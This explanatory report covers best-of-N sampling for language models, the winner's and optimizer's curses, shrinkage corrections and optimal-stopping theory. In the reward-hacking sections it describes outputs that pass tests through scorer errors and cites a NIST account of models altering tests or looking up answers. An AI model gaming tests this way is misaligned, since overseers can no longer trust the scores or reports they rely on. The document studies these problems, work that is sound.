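# Selecting the best of many samples: effects on output quality, reward hacking and evaluation results

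## Drawing many times and keeping the best

Selecting the best of many samples means producing several candidates by a process whose output varies, scoring each one, and keeping the top scorer. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, may draw several answers to a question and show the user only the winner. They may also test a model several times, or test several versions of it, and publish the best figure. The method is simple and often gives better answers, but the score seldom matches exactly what people want from the answer or the model. Drawing more candidates raises both the chance of getting a good one and the chance that one wins because of an error in the score.

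### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The model uses the new token when computing the next probabilities, so a different pick early on can change the rest of the answer. Someone who asks a chat assistant the same question five times may well get five different answers, some better than others.

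A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, yet the output can still vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this variation mainly to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the big number, it gets zero instead of 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is picked when two are almost tied.

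An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and grades its outputs. Because the outputs vary, a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. For this reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends several trials of each task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, gives the same advice. Repeating a test reduces the noise if the tester averages the results, but a tester who keeps only the highest result is selecting the best of several samples.

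### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is selection among a model's outputs to a single prompt, with N standing for the number of candidates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set it out as a short procedure:

1. Draw N outputs from the model for the same prompt, each independently of the others.
2. Compute a score for each output.
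3. Return the output with the highest score.

The model that supplies the outputs is the reference model, and it stays unchanged throughout.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models with human judgements, gives a small worked example with five prompts and four outputs for each. For one prompt, the outputs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is selected. For another, they score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so the last is selected. An output for a third prompt scores 0.7 but is not selected, because another output for that prompt scores 0.9. Each output is compared only with the others for the same prompt, so a selected output can still be mediocre.

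Lambert uses this table to explain rejection sampling, which selects the best samples in the same way as best-of-N but then trains the model on them. Best-of-N doesn't include this training step. According to Lambert, developers often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query.

The method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. A larger N also raises the chance that a strong answer is among the candidates, but the method returns that answer only if it gets the highest score.

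### Proxy score and true quality

Suppose someone asks for a summary of a long contract. A good summary gets the contract right and includes the clauses the reader will later need. How well it does this is its true quality, a term this report uses for how good an output or a model is by the standard that matters. The reader could check the summary against the contract, but the summary was supposed to save her that work. So whoever picks among ten summaries uses a proxy score, which is a quicker measure that stands in for true quality when choosing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that proxies are used more generally because people's real preferences are expensive to collect and hard to observe, and because properties such as truthfulness are hard to define simply enough for a program to apply.

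Selecting by a proxy score can work well even when the score is very inaccurate. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that overstates the quality of every output by the same amount. The top scorer is still the best output. Errors do harm when they change the order of the candidates, especially when they put a bad output on top.

Developers mostly use two kinds of scorer to choose the best sample. The first is a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score and is usually trained on human preferences. People see two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and training adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to score higher. Developers commonly build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

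Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of such comparisons, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, presumably because it was right, or at least more up to date. But it was also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the data does not record why the person preferred it. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs can end up rewarding length and caution as well as correctness.

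A verifier is a test or model that accepts or rejects an output. A common example is a suite of unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check what it does. Anthropic describes a coding task to fix a website login that users can bypass by leaving the password field empty. Two of the tests check that the repaired code rejects an empty password and a missing one. A program that rejected every password, including the correct ones, would pass both tests, though Anthropic's example also includes other checks, such as a review of code quality by a language model. Because a verifier only accepts or rejects, several candidates may pass, and best-of-N then has to choose among them, for instance at random.

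Verifiers avoid much of the noise in human preferences, but they work only where a program or a model can check the answer. Even there, as Liu and colleagues note, they usually measure only a narrow part of quality and miss things like tone and helpfulness. A language model acting as judge, given a list of criteria in its prompt, can return a mark out of ten like a reward model, or a pass or fail like a verifier.

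### Reward hacking without training or intent

Reward hacking is getting a high proxy score through errors in the score, without the quality it is meant to measure. Examples include the program that rejects every password and a long, polite, wrong answer that a reward model ranks first. Related terms include specification gaming and reward overoptimization.

Researchers differ on how much has to go wrong before something counts as reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-N safer, describes it as outcomes that score high but are low in quality. Khalaf and colleagues base their formal definition on a decline in true quality while the proxy score keeps rising. Wahi accepts such a decline as a sign of trouble but thinks requiring one is too narrow, since an exploit may raise the score without changing quality. The wider usage seems better, because a user who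 pays for fifty draws and gets an answer no better than the first has wasted money even if quality didn't fall.

Much of the writing on reward hacking concerns training, in which repeated updates push a model toward whatever scores well, but selecting among samples can produce the same result without updating the model. If a scorer gives credit for length and doesn't check facts closely, the best-scoring of thirty-two answers from the reference model will tend to be one of the longer ones, whether or not it is right. According to Wahi, nothing in the process has to represent the scorer's flaw, because keeping the high-scoring answers is enough to favor answers that exploit it.

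In the login task, drawing many samples can make a rare accident likely. Suppose a model almost never finds the proper repair, but once in a hundred attempts writes code that passes the two tests by rejecting everybody. A user who draws once will probably get a visible failure, but one who draws five hundred times and keeps whatever passes will very likely keep at least one of these bad repairs, and perhaps nothing else. This is related to the winner's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring candidate's score to overstate its true quality.

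None of this requires the model to intend anything. Language models do sometimes cheat more actively. In a 2025 account of cheating in AI evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that altered the tests or looked up the answers online, but it sets aside whether the models understood that they were breaking a rule. The validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. By that standard, a blunder that happens to score well and gets selected is as bad as a deliberate trick. It is arguably harder to notice, since the record of the winning attempt may contain no sign of trickery.

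### Outputs, runs and evaluators

Best-of-N picks the best of several outputs for one prompt. People can also select this way among runs or variants of a model under test, or among evaluators. The arithmetic is similar in each case, but the consequences for the person relying on the result are very different.

Whoever operates the system chooses among its outputs. This is usually a developer whose software picks automatically, using a reward model or a verifier. A programmer who sets N, the number of samples, to sixteen knows that the answer beat fifteen others, while a subscriber to a chat product generally sees one answer and isn't told how many were drawn. Scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, can also include this kind of selection. For example, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct.

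When the selection is among runs or variants of a model, each candidate is a whole test result. The chooser is whoever runs the evaluation, often the company that built the model, and the proxy score is the benchmark score, which stands in for the model's ability. The tester can get another candidate in many ways, such as running the same test again, rewording the instructions, allowing the model more reasoning, or using a slightly different version of the model. Readers of the published score learn how many candidates there were only if the tester tells them.

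Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, are the best-known case. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, readers who took the scores to describe one model were mistaken, even if each score was accurate for the version tested.

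Someone can also keep the model fixed and choose among evaluators, such as AI judges, benchmarks or auditing firms, based on the verdict each one gives or the verdict they expect it to give. AI judges can disagree about the same work, and *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, warns that the choice of judge can materially change the reported outcome.

A company may be able to choose its own auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises current American proposals for allowing this. Under these proposals, a government would license private organisations to certify AI developers, but the developers would typically select and pay their own certifier. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five such organisations. The public could look up how many certifiers were available, but would not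 necessarily learn how many the developer had approached or why it chose the one it did. A developer can also pick a lenient auditor by reputation before any audit takes place, which leaves no discarded result to find.

### Selective reporting and evaluation shopping

Selective reporting is choosing which results to publish based on how they came out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. Selective reporting can also happen within a single study, as when researchers collect eight outcome measures and report only the two that showed a significant effect.

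Evaluation shopping is trying several runs, test setups, model variants or evaluators and presenting the most favourable result. It overlaps with selective reporting but begins earlier, when a developer produces extra results to choose from, for example by rerunning a benchmark until it gets a good score. In selective reporting, a team that published only the best of eight measures may have had a good reason to collect them all, and went wrong only at publication.

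*GardenBench* (2026) describes language model evaluation as largely a closed-door practice in which providers often publish their own results selectively. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes what audit reports should contain, adds that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game the audit and influence the report's contents.

Trying many setups can still be legitimate. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak, so a tester who wants to know what the model can do has to experiment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this, and asks testers to record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and why they made their final choice. Readers need that record to tell whether a score came from the first attempt or the fortieth, and to judge how much of it might be due to the search.

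The favourable score is sometimes the low one, as in tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A developer that selects the most favourable of these results keeps the minimum, so the published figure errs toward making the model look safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of a developer that publishes only the results it obtained with safeguards switched on. The model then appears less dangerous than it might be once users get around the safeguards.

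## What taking the maximum does to a score and to true quality

### The expected maximum of N draws

Suppose the scores of a model's outputs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The standard deviation measures spread, and here it means that about two thirds of scores fall between −1 and 1. The score of a single output averages zero. The higher of two scores averages 0.56, the best of ten 1.54, the best of twenty 1.87 and the best of a hundred 2.51.

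For any other normal distribution, the expected maximum is the mean plus the standard deviation times the matching value above. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page with code, gives an example in which the highest of five draws from a distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 averages 12.33. Likewise, if a model's benchmark score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 3 points above the model's mean score. The normal distribution is symmetric, so a developer who keeps the lowest of ten results on a weapons test gets a figure that is, on average, too low by the same amount.

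The calculation behind these values is short. The best of N draws is below some value x only if all N of them are. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance for the maximum is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

E[max] = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve itself. For two draws the answer is 1/√π, or 0.56. For large N a computer has to do the integral numerically.

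The expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution grows very slowly with N. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed it as 2.25 for 50 draws, 3.04 for 500, 4.86 for a million and 6.09 for a billion, so it less than triples between 50 draws and a billion. Growth is slow because the tail of the bell curve thins out so fast, roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N draws tends to sit near the value x that about one draw in N would exceed, so e^(−x²/2) is roughly 1/N and x is roughly √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm.

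That square root is also a strict upper bound on the expected maximum. It is a bad estimate of the maximum, though people often use it as one. It gives 2.80 for 50 draws and 3.53 for 500. DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it as an approximation unless N is "fantastically large".

The maximum grows slowly when a distribution has thin tails, but it can grow much faster when the tails are heavy. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, and the median of its maximum grows in proportion to N, reaching about 46 for a hundred draws. If a scorer is usually accurate but occasionally makes an enormous mistake, the values for a normal distribution will understate how high the winning score can go.

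### True quality under a noisy score

To find out what the winner is actually worth, we need a model of how scores go wrong. The simplest one is

score = true quality + noise

where both parts are normal, the noise averages zero, and the noise in an output's score has nothing to do with how good the output is. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the score is then the variance of quality plus the variance of the noise. The share that comes from quality is called the reliability:

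reliability = variance of quality / variance of score

An output that scores above average may be a good output, an ordinary one with a lucky error, or a bit of both. If a score is some distance above average, the true quality of outputs with that score is, on average, above average by that distance times the reliability. The rule also holds for the winner of a best-of-N selection, because the choice depends only on the scores, and once the winner's score is known, the other candidates' scores give no further information about how good the winner is. So the winner's expected gain in true quality is its expected gain in score multiplied by the reliability.

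If quality and noise both have standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and a reliability of one half. The best of ten samples scores 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 above average, and its true quality is 1.09 above average. The best of a hundred samples scores 3.55 above average, and its true quality is 1.77 above average. The table adds three cases, with every figure measured from the average output.

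| Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of noise | Reliability | Best of 10: score | Best of 10: true quality | Best of 100: score | Best of 100: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 4.87 | 0.49 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 | 2.51 | 0 |

Selection inflates the winner's score in every row that has noise in it. But in the second and third rows it also finds better outputs, and it finds better ones from a hundred draws than from ten. Someone who has to pick one candidate should still pick the top scorer, because nothing else she knows would do better on average, but she should expect its true quality to be lower than its score. Whether a selected output is a good choice and whether its score is a good estimate are separate questions, so an inflated score doesn't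 mean the selection was worthless.

The noisiest scorer produces the highest winning scores. At a noise level of 3, the winner among ten samples scores 4.87, more than twice the winning score at a noise level of 1, but its true quality is less than half as high. A developer comparing two reward models by their winning scores could therefore easily prefer the worse one.

A noisy score also often misses the best candidate. When noise varies as much as quality, the higher-scoring of two candidates is the better one three times in four. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the highest-scoring one is also the best falls towards zero for any imperfect score. The loss in quality is less severe than this suggests, because with many candidates the runners-up in quality are also very good. In the second row of the table, the highest-scoring of a hundred candidates has about 70% of the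 quality advantage that selecting with a perfect score would give.

If the scorer makes a fresh error each time it scores an answer, scoring fewer candidates several times each can produce a better winner. With the third row's noise and a budget of a hundred scorings, scoring a hundred candidates once each gives a winner whose true quality is 0.79 above average. Scoring ten candidates ten times each and averaging cuts the noise variance from 9 to 0.9 and raises the winner's true quality to 1.12 above average. Averaging may help with an AI judge whose verdict varies from one run to the next, but it doesn't help with a reward model that gives the same answer the same wrong score every time.

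All of this assumes that the noise is equally large at every level of quality and score. If errors grow in the upper tail, drawing more samples can reduce true quality. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that accuracy on a grade-school maths test fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 samples.

In the last row the candidates are identical in quality, so the whole gain in score is noise. This happens when someone runs one model through the same benchmark ten times and publishes the best run, because all ten runs measure the same model with the same ability. In best-of-N sampling on a single prompt, the outputs usually differ in quality, so picking the highest-scoring one gives the user a better output than a random draw would.

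### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The winner's curse takes its name from auctions of oil drilling rights. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining, an American oil company, won nearly everything it bid on at one sale of leases in the Gulf of Mexico. It had bid too much, and was short of money for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, the company bought nothing at the next sale because its geologists had lowered their estimates of success, its geophysicists had reduced the estimated size of the targets, and a researcher had taken off about another 30 percent, each without knowing about the others.

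Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, who worked on the problem at the company, published their explanation in 1971. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth about the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts' estimate of the oil. Even if the estimates are right on average, some will be too high, and the company with the highest estimate will tend to bid the most and win. As with identical candidates, the differences between the estimates are all error, because the tract has only one true value.

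*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two ways the winner of an auction can be cursed. The winning company may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or the tract may be worth less than the experts estimated, so that the company is disappointed even if it makes a profit. The second is closer to best-of-N sampling, where the user may well be better off with the winning sample but gets lower quality than its score indicated.

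Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. The winner can overpay even when bidders underestimate the value on average, if their estimates vary widely enough.

More competitors make the problem worse, as expected, because the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of bidders. In laboratory auctions run by John Kagel and Dan Levin, small groups of bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted for rational players. Groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction, although theory predicted a profit of $4.68. A bidder with more rivals should discount her estimate more heavily, but the subjects bid more aggressively.

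The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One analysis that Thaler cites covered 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another used a lower discount rate and found that the companies would have made money, though 12 of the 18 frequent bidders would have made more by bidding less. According to the survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, economists have often hotly debated whether the curse exists. They disagree about how people bid, not about the statistical fact that the highest of several unbiased estimates of the same thing is on average too high. A bidder who understands this can bid less, and Atlantic settled on bidding roughly 30 percent of its own estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

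The same effect appears without rivals when one person estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this version its name. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates are correct on average with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 and gets zero.

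The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. If those values are evenly spaced one standard deviation apart, the disappointment averages 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%, because a clearly better option usually gets the highest estimate without much luck. These figures are from *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed an error in the original simulation. The 2006 paper had reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a spacing of one standard deviation, so it considerably understated how much of the curse remains when options differ.

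### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates before believing them. The decision maker starts with a prior, a distribution describing what the true values are likely to be before any scores come in, and combines it with each score using Bayes' rule. When everything is normal, this gives

adjusted estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the average. In the example where quality and noise vary equally, the best of ten scored 2.18 above average. Shrinkage halves that to 1.09, which is the winner's expected true quality. When the candidates are identical, reliability is zero and every score shrinks to the average.

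The number of candidates, N, doesn't appear in the formula. A score of 2.18 shrinks to 1.09 whether it belongs to the best of ten draws or to the only one. More draws lead to higher winning scores and so to larger corrections, but the proportion stays the same. N is still useful to a reader who sees only one published score. The formula requires the average and the reliability, and such a reader usually knows neither, so N is among the few clues to how much of the score is luck.

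Shrinkage can change which candidate wins only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality varies around a mean of 0, and both quality and the noise in a single scoring have standard deviation 1. One answer was scored once and got 3.0, and another was scored four times and averaged 2.2. The first score has a reliability of 0.5 and shrinks to 1.5. Averaging four scorings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so the second has a reliability of 0.8 and shrinks to 1.76. The second answer is the better choice, though a plain maximum would have picked the first. Without shrinkage, selection favors the candidates that were tested least.

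Shrinkage removes the bias only if the prior is right. Someone who assumes a reliability of one half when the candidates are identical will shrink the best score of ten from 1.54 to 0.77, and will still expect a gain when the true gain is zero.

One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the candidates' scores. The variance of the scores minus the variance of the noise is an estimate of how much the candidates differ in quality. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this general approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Ten candidates give only a rough idea of the spread, so it would help to pool scores from many prompts.

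Geneticists have the same problem on a larger scale. They measure the effects of very many genetic variants, and the ones that look strongest are partly lucky. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method based on Tweedie's formula, which needs no prior at all. For a score z whose noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the expected true value is

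z + (d/dz) log p(z)

where p is the distribution of all the scores, which the researcher can estimate from the data. If p is a bell curve centred on zero with variance 2, as in the example with equal quality and noise, the second term is −z/2 and the formula halves the score, just as before. The catch is that it depends on the slope of p at the winner's score, and there are few scores up there to estimate it from.

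Technology companies face the winner's curse when they test many product changes on random groups of users and launch the ones that seem to work. This selection inflates the estimated effects and invalidates the usual confidence intervals. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to these experiments.

### How far best-of-N moves the outputs

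Real scores are often far from normally distributed. But best-of-N uses only their order, so we can describe its effect without assuming a particular distribution. To do this, we can replace each score with its percentile u, the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score lower. An output at u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the model would produce for that prompt. If ties are negligible, the percentile of a single random output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues make this assumption and argue that it loses little generality.

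The best of N draws is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N. The density of the winner's percentile is therefore

N u^(N−1)

and its mean is N/(N+1). The best of ten is on average at the 91st percentile and the best of a hundred at the 99th. There is also a way to see this without calculus. Draw one more output after the selection. It is the highest of all N+1 draws with probability 1/(N+1), so the earlier winner beats it the rest of the time. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that N/(N+1) is an upper limit on this win rate in general, since ties can only lower it.

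Selection also changes how likely each output is, but best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely, because each draw has only the original chance of producing it. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million samples will be the result of best-of-100 at most once in ten thousand runs, and an answer that the model never gives will never be selected. Wahi contrasts this with training, which can make extremely unlikely behavior routine.

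The usual summary of the overall change is the KL divergence. To compute it, take the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs that the new process produces. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N the ratio at percentile u is N u^(N−1), whose logarithm is log N + (N−1) log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/N, so the divergence comes to

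log N − (N−1)/N

This is 0.19 for two draws, 1.40 for ten, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand. It grows without limit, but each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3. Developers generally want a small divergence because a model that stays close to the reference model will probably keep its existing abilities. Beirami and colleagues conclude that fewer than a thousand draws can give a very good trade-off between win rate and divergence.

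The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed after researchers had treated it as exact for years. The derivation above treats percentiles as continuous, which amounts to assuming that the model never gives the same output twice. That is nearly true for long answers, where even the most likely wording is very improbable. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, so the bound is tight as long as N²δ is much smaller than one. For a hundred draws and a δ of one in a billion, the error is at most 0.00002.

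The bound is loose when the top-scoring output is already fairly common in the model's original outputs. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that rates 1 higher. After a few draws, best-of-N returns 1 almost every time, so further draws change almost nothing. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62 at a hundred draws and keeps rising. The formula may also greatly overestimate how far selection has moved the model on yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and short numerical answers.

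Neither the percentile nor the divergence measures true quality. A scorer that ranked essays purely by length would select the longest of ten, and that essay would also be at the 91st percentile of scores on average, with a divergence of about 1.40.

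## When to stop drawing: search theory applied to repeated sampling

Each extra draw adds less to the best score than the one before but still takes computation and time, so at some point another draw isn't worth taking. Decades before language models existed, economists worked out when to stop searching for shoppers comparing prices and workers looking for jobs.

### Fixing the number of draws in advance

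Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, asked how many sellers a buyer should visit when they charge different prices for the same goods. Suppose half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. If she visits two and buys from the cheaper, she pays $2.25 on average, and with three visits $2.125. Each additional visit saves half as much as the one before. Stigler advises adding visits to the plan until the expected saving from one more falls to its cost.

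He also reports that in February 1959, 27 Chicago dealers quoted an average of $2,436 for the same Chevrolet, with a standard deviation of $42. If such quotes are roughly normally distributed, visiting a second dealer lowers the expected lowest price by about $24, a third by $12, a fourth by $8 and a fifth by $6. A buyer who counts each visit as a $7 cost should plan to visit four dealers. If the standard deviation were twice as large, each saving would double and she should plan to visit seven.

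Best-of-N sampling is a search of this kind, because the developer sets N before seeing any outputs. The practical advantage is that a server can produce all N at once. The disadvantage is that best-of-N draws all N samples even if the first is as good as any the model could produce. Similarly, a buyer who has settled on visiting four dealers visits the other three even if the first offers the lowest price in Chicago.

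### Taking offers one at a time

*Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) studies a job seeker who gets one offer at a time and either accepts it or pays to see another. She knows how offers are distributed, but not what the next one will be.

Suppose her best offer so far is worth z, and one more draw X costs c. If X turns out higher than z, she gains X − z. If it turns out lower, she keeps z and has lost only the cost. The draw is worth making as long as the expected gain exceeds c. The reservation value is the z at which the two are equal:

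c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side falls as z rises, so only one value of z solves the equation. The searcher keeps drawing until her best draw reaches that value. Her best so far can't get worse, so once a draw isn't worth its cost, no later draw will be. She therefore needs to think only one draw ahead. Her standard also stays the same throughout, so she never wants to go back to an offer she refused, and it doesn't matter whether she can.

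Take offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, at a cost of 0.02 per draw. The chance of beating z is 1 − z, and the average gain when that happens is half of 1 − z, so

(1 − z)² / 2 = 0.02

and z is 0.80. One offer in five is that good, so the search takes five draws on average. The accepted offer lies somewhere between 0.80 and 1 and averages 0.90. Subtracting 0.10 for the five draws leaves 0.80, the same as the reservation value. This is no coincidence. By the definition of z, each draw brings an expected c above z, and it also costs c, so the two cancel.

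A searcher who fixes N in advance gets N/(N+1) on average and pays 0.02 for each draw. Her best plan is six.

| Plan | Average number of draws | Average value obtained | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first offer of 0.80 or more | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Best of 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Best of 6 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Best of 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The sequential searcher gets better offers from fewer draws because she keeps drawing only when every offer so far has been poor. Nearly half of her searches end within three draws, and about a quarter go past six. In this example, a searcher who averages N draws gets an average value of 1 − 1/(2N), and a fixed plan needs 2N − 1 draws to match that, so stopping at the right moment can save almost half the draws.

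The example also fits language models fairly directly, because the percentiles of a model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule is then to return the first output in the top fifth, but it is hard to know which outputs those are.

### What makes a search longer

A lower cost per draw raises the reservation value. In the uniform example, cutting the cost from 0.02 to 0.005 raises the reservation value to 0.90 and doubles the average number of draws to ten. The average total cost still halves, from 0.10 to 0.05. The same reasoning applies to a tester who reruns a benchmark or a company that approaches one auditor after another.

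More dispersed offers have the same effect. If offers run only from 0.25 to 0.75, with the average still 0.5 and the cost still 0.02, the reservation value is 0.61 and the search takes about three and a half draws on average. Widening the range back to 0 to 1 adds both worse and better offers, and the searcher benefits because she can turn down the worse ones. Raising every offer by the same amount raises her reservation value by that amount but doesn't change the expected length of the search. A stronger model therefore doesn't need more or fewer samples just because its average output is better. The number it needs depends on how much its outputs differ.

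A searcher who is wrong about the distribution can do badly. McCall notes that an over-optimistic job seeker stays unemployed too long. In the uniform example, someone who believes offers run from 0.1 to 1.1 holds out for 0.90. She expects to need five draws but needs ten, and nets 0.75 instead of 0.80. If she believes they run from 0.2 to 1.2, she holds out for 1.0 and never stops. Pessimism does less harm here. A searcher who underestimates every offer by 0.1 accepts anything above 0.70 and nets 0.78.

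### Pandora's rule

So far, every draw has come from the same distribution at the same cost. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the problem for sources that differ in both. In the usual version, each closed box contains a prize of unknown value and has its own opening cost. The searcher, Pandora, knows the distribution of each box's prize, opens as many boxes as she likes, and keeps one prize.

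With many boxes, Pandora has a huge number of possible strategies, since what she opens next could depend on everything she has found. Weitzman proved that a simple rule is optimal. She computes a reservation value for each box from the same equation as before, using only that box's cost and distribution. She then opens the boxes in order from the highest reservation value down, and stops when her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

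Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) repeat Weitzman's example in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*. Box A costs 15 to open and holds 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and holds 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Box A has a higher average prize (77.5 against 48), a lower cost and less risk, but box B has a higher reservation value. The reservation value z solves 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15 for box A, giving 70, and 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20 for box B, giving 140. Pandora should therefore open box B first. If it holds 240 she stops, and if it is empty she opens box A, for an expected 78 after costs. If she starts with box A, box B is worth opening whatever she finds, so she always pays for both and expects only 75.

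For language models, this means it can be better to try an erratic model that occasionally gives brilliant answers before a reliable but mediocre one, as long as the user can recognize a brilliant answer.

### Stopping early with language models

Pandora's rule reduces to McCall's single standard when all the boxes are alike, as they are when the samples come from one model. But nobody knows in advance how a model's scores will be distributed on a new prompt.

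Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate the distribution of scores while drawing samples. After a minimum number of samples, their algorithm exponentiates the scores above the median and fits an exponential distribution to the results. It uses this fit to compute a deliberately high estimate of the reservation value, and stops once the best output beats that estimate. The high estimate guards against stopping too soon because of a few poor samples, and the margin shrinks as the algorithm draws more.

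Reward model scores also fall on very different scales for different prompts, so a score of 3 may be easy to reach on one prompt and impossible on another. Kalayci and colleagues convert each score into an acceptance rate, using the estimated 99th percentile of scores for the prompt as a benchmark. Outputs at or above the benchmark get a rate of 1. For lower-scoring outputs, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning score differences into preference probabilities. The rate is twice the model's probability that a person would prefer the output to the benchmark, so an output one point below the benchmark gets 0.54.

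They tested the method on 200 prompts with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For each of the 1,600 combinations, they generated 960 outputs and replayed them in 100 random orders. For acceptance rates of 0.75 and up, the algorithm needed 15% to 35% fewer outputs than the fixed N that reached the same rate, and it saved most at the strictest targets. This saving is useful but well short of the near-halving in the uniform example, where the searcher knew the distribution from the start. With equal numbers of draws, the algorithm beat best-of-N in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings, counting a tie as half a win. The same reward models supplied the scores for stopping and for judging the results, so the experiment shows only that the algorithm can reach a given score with fewer outputs.

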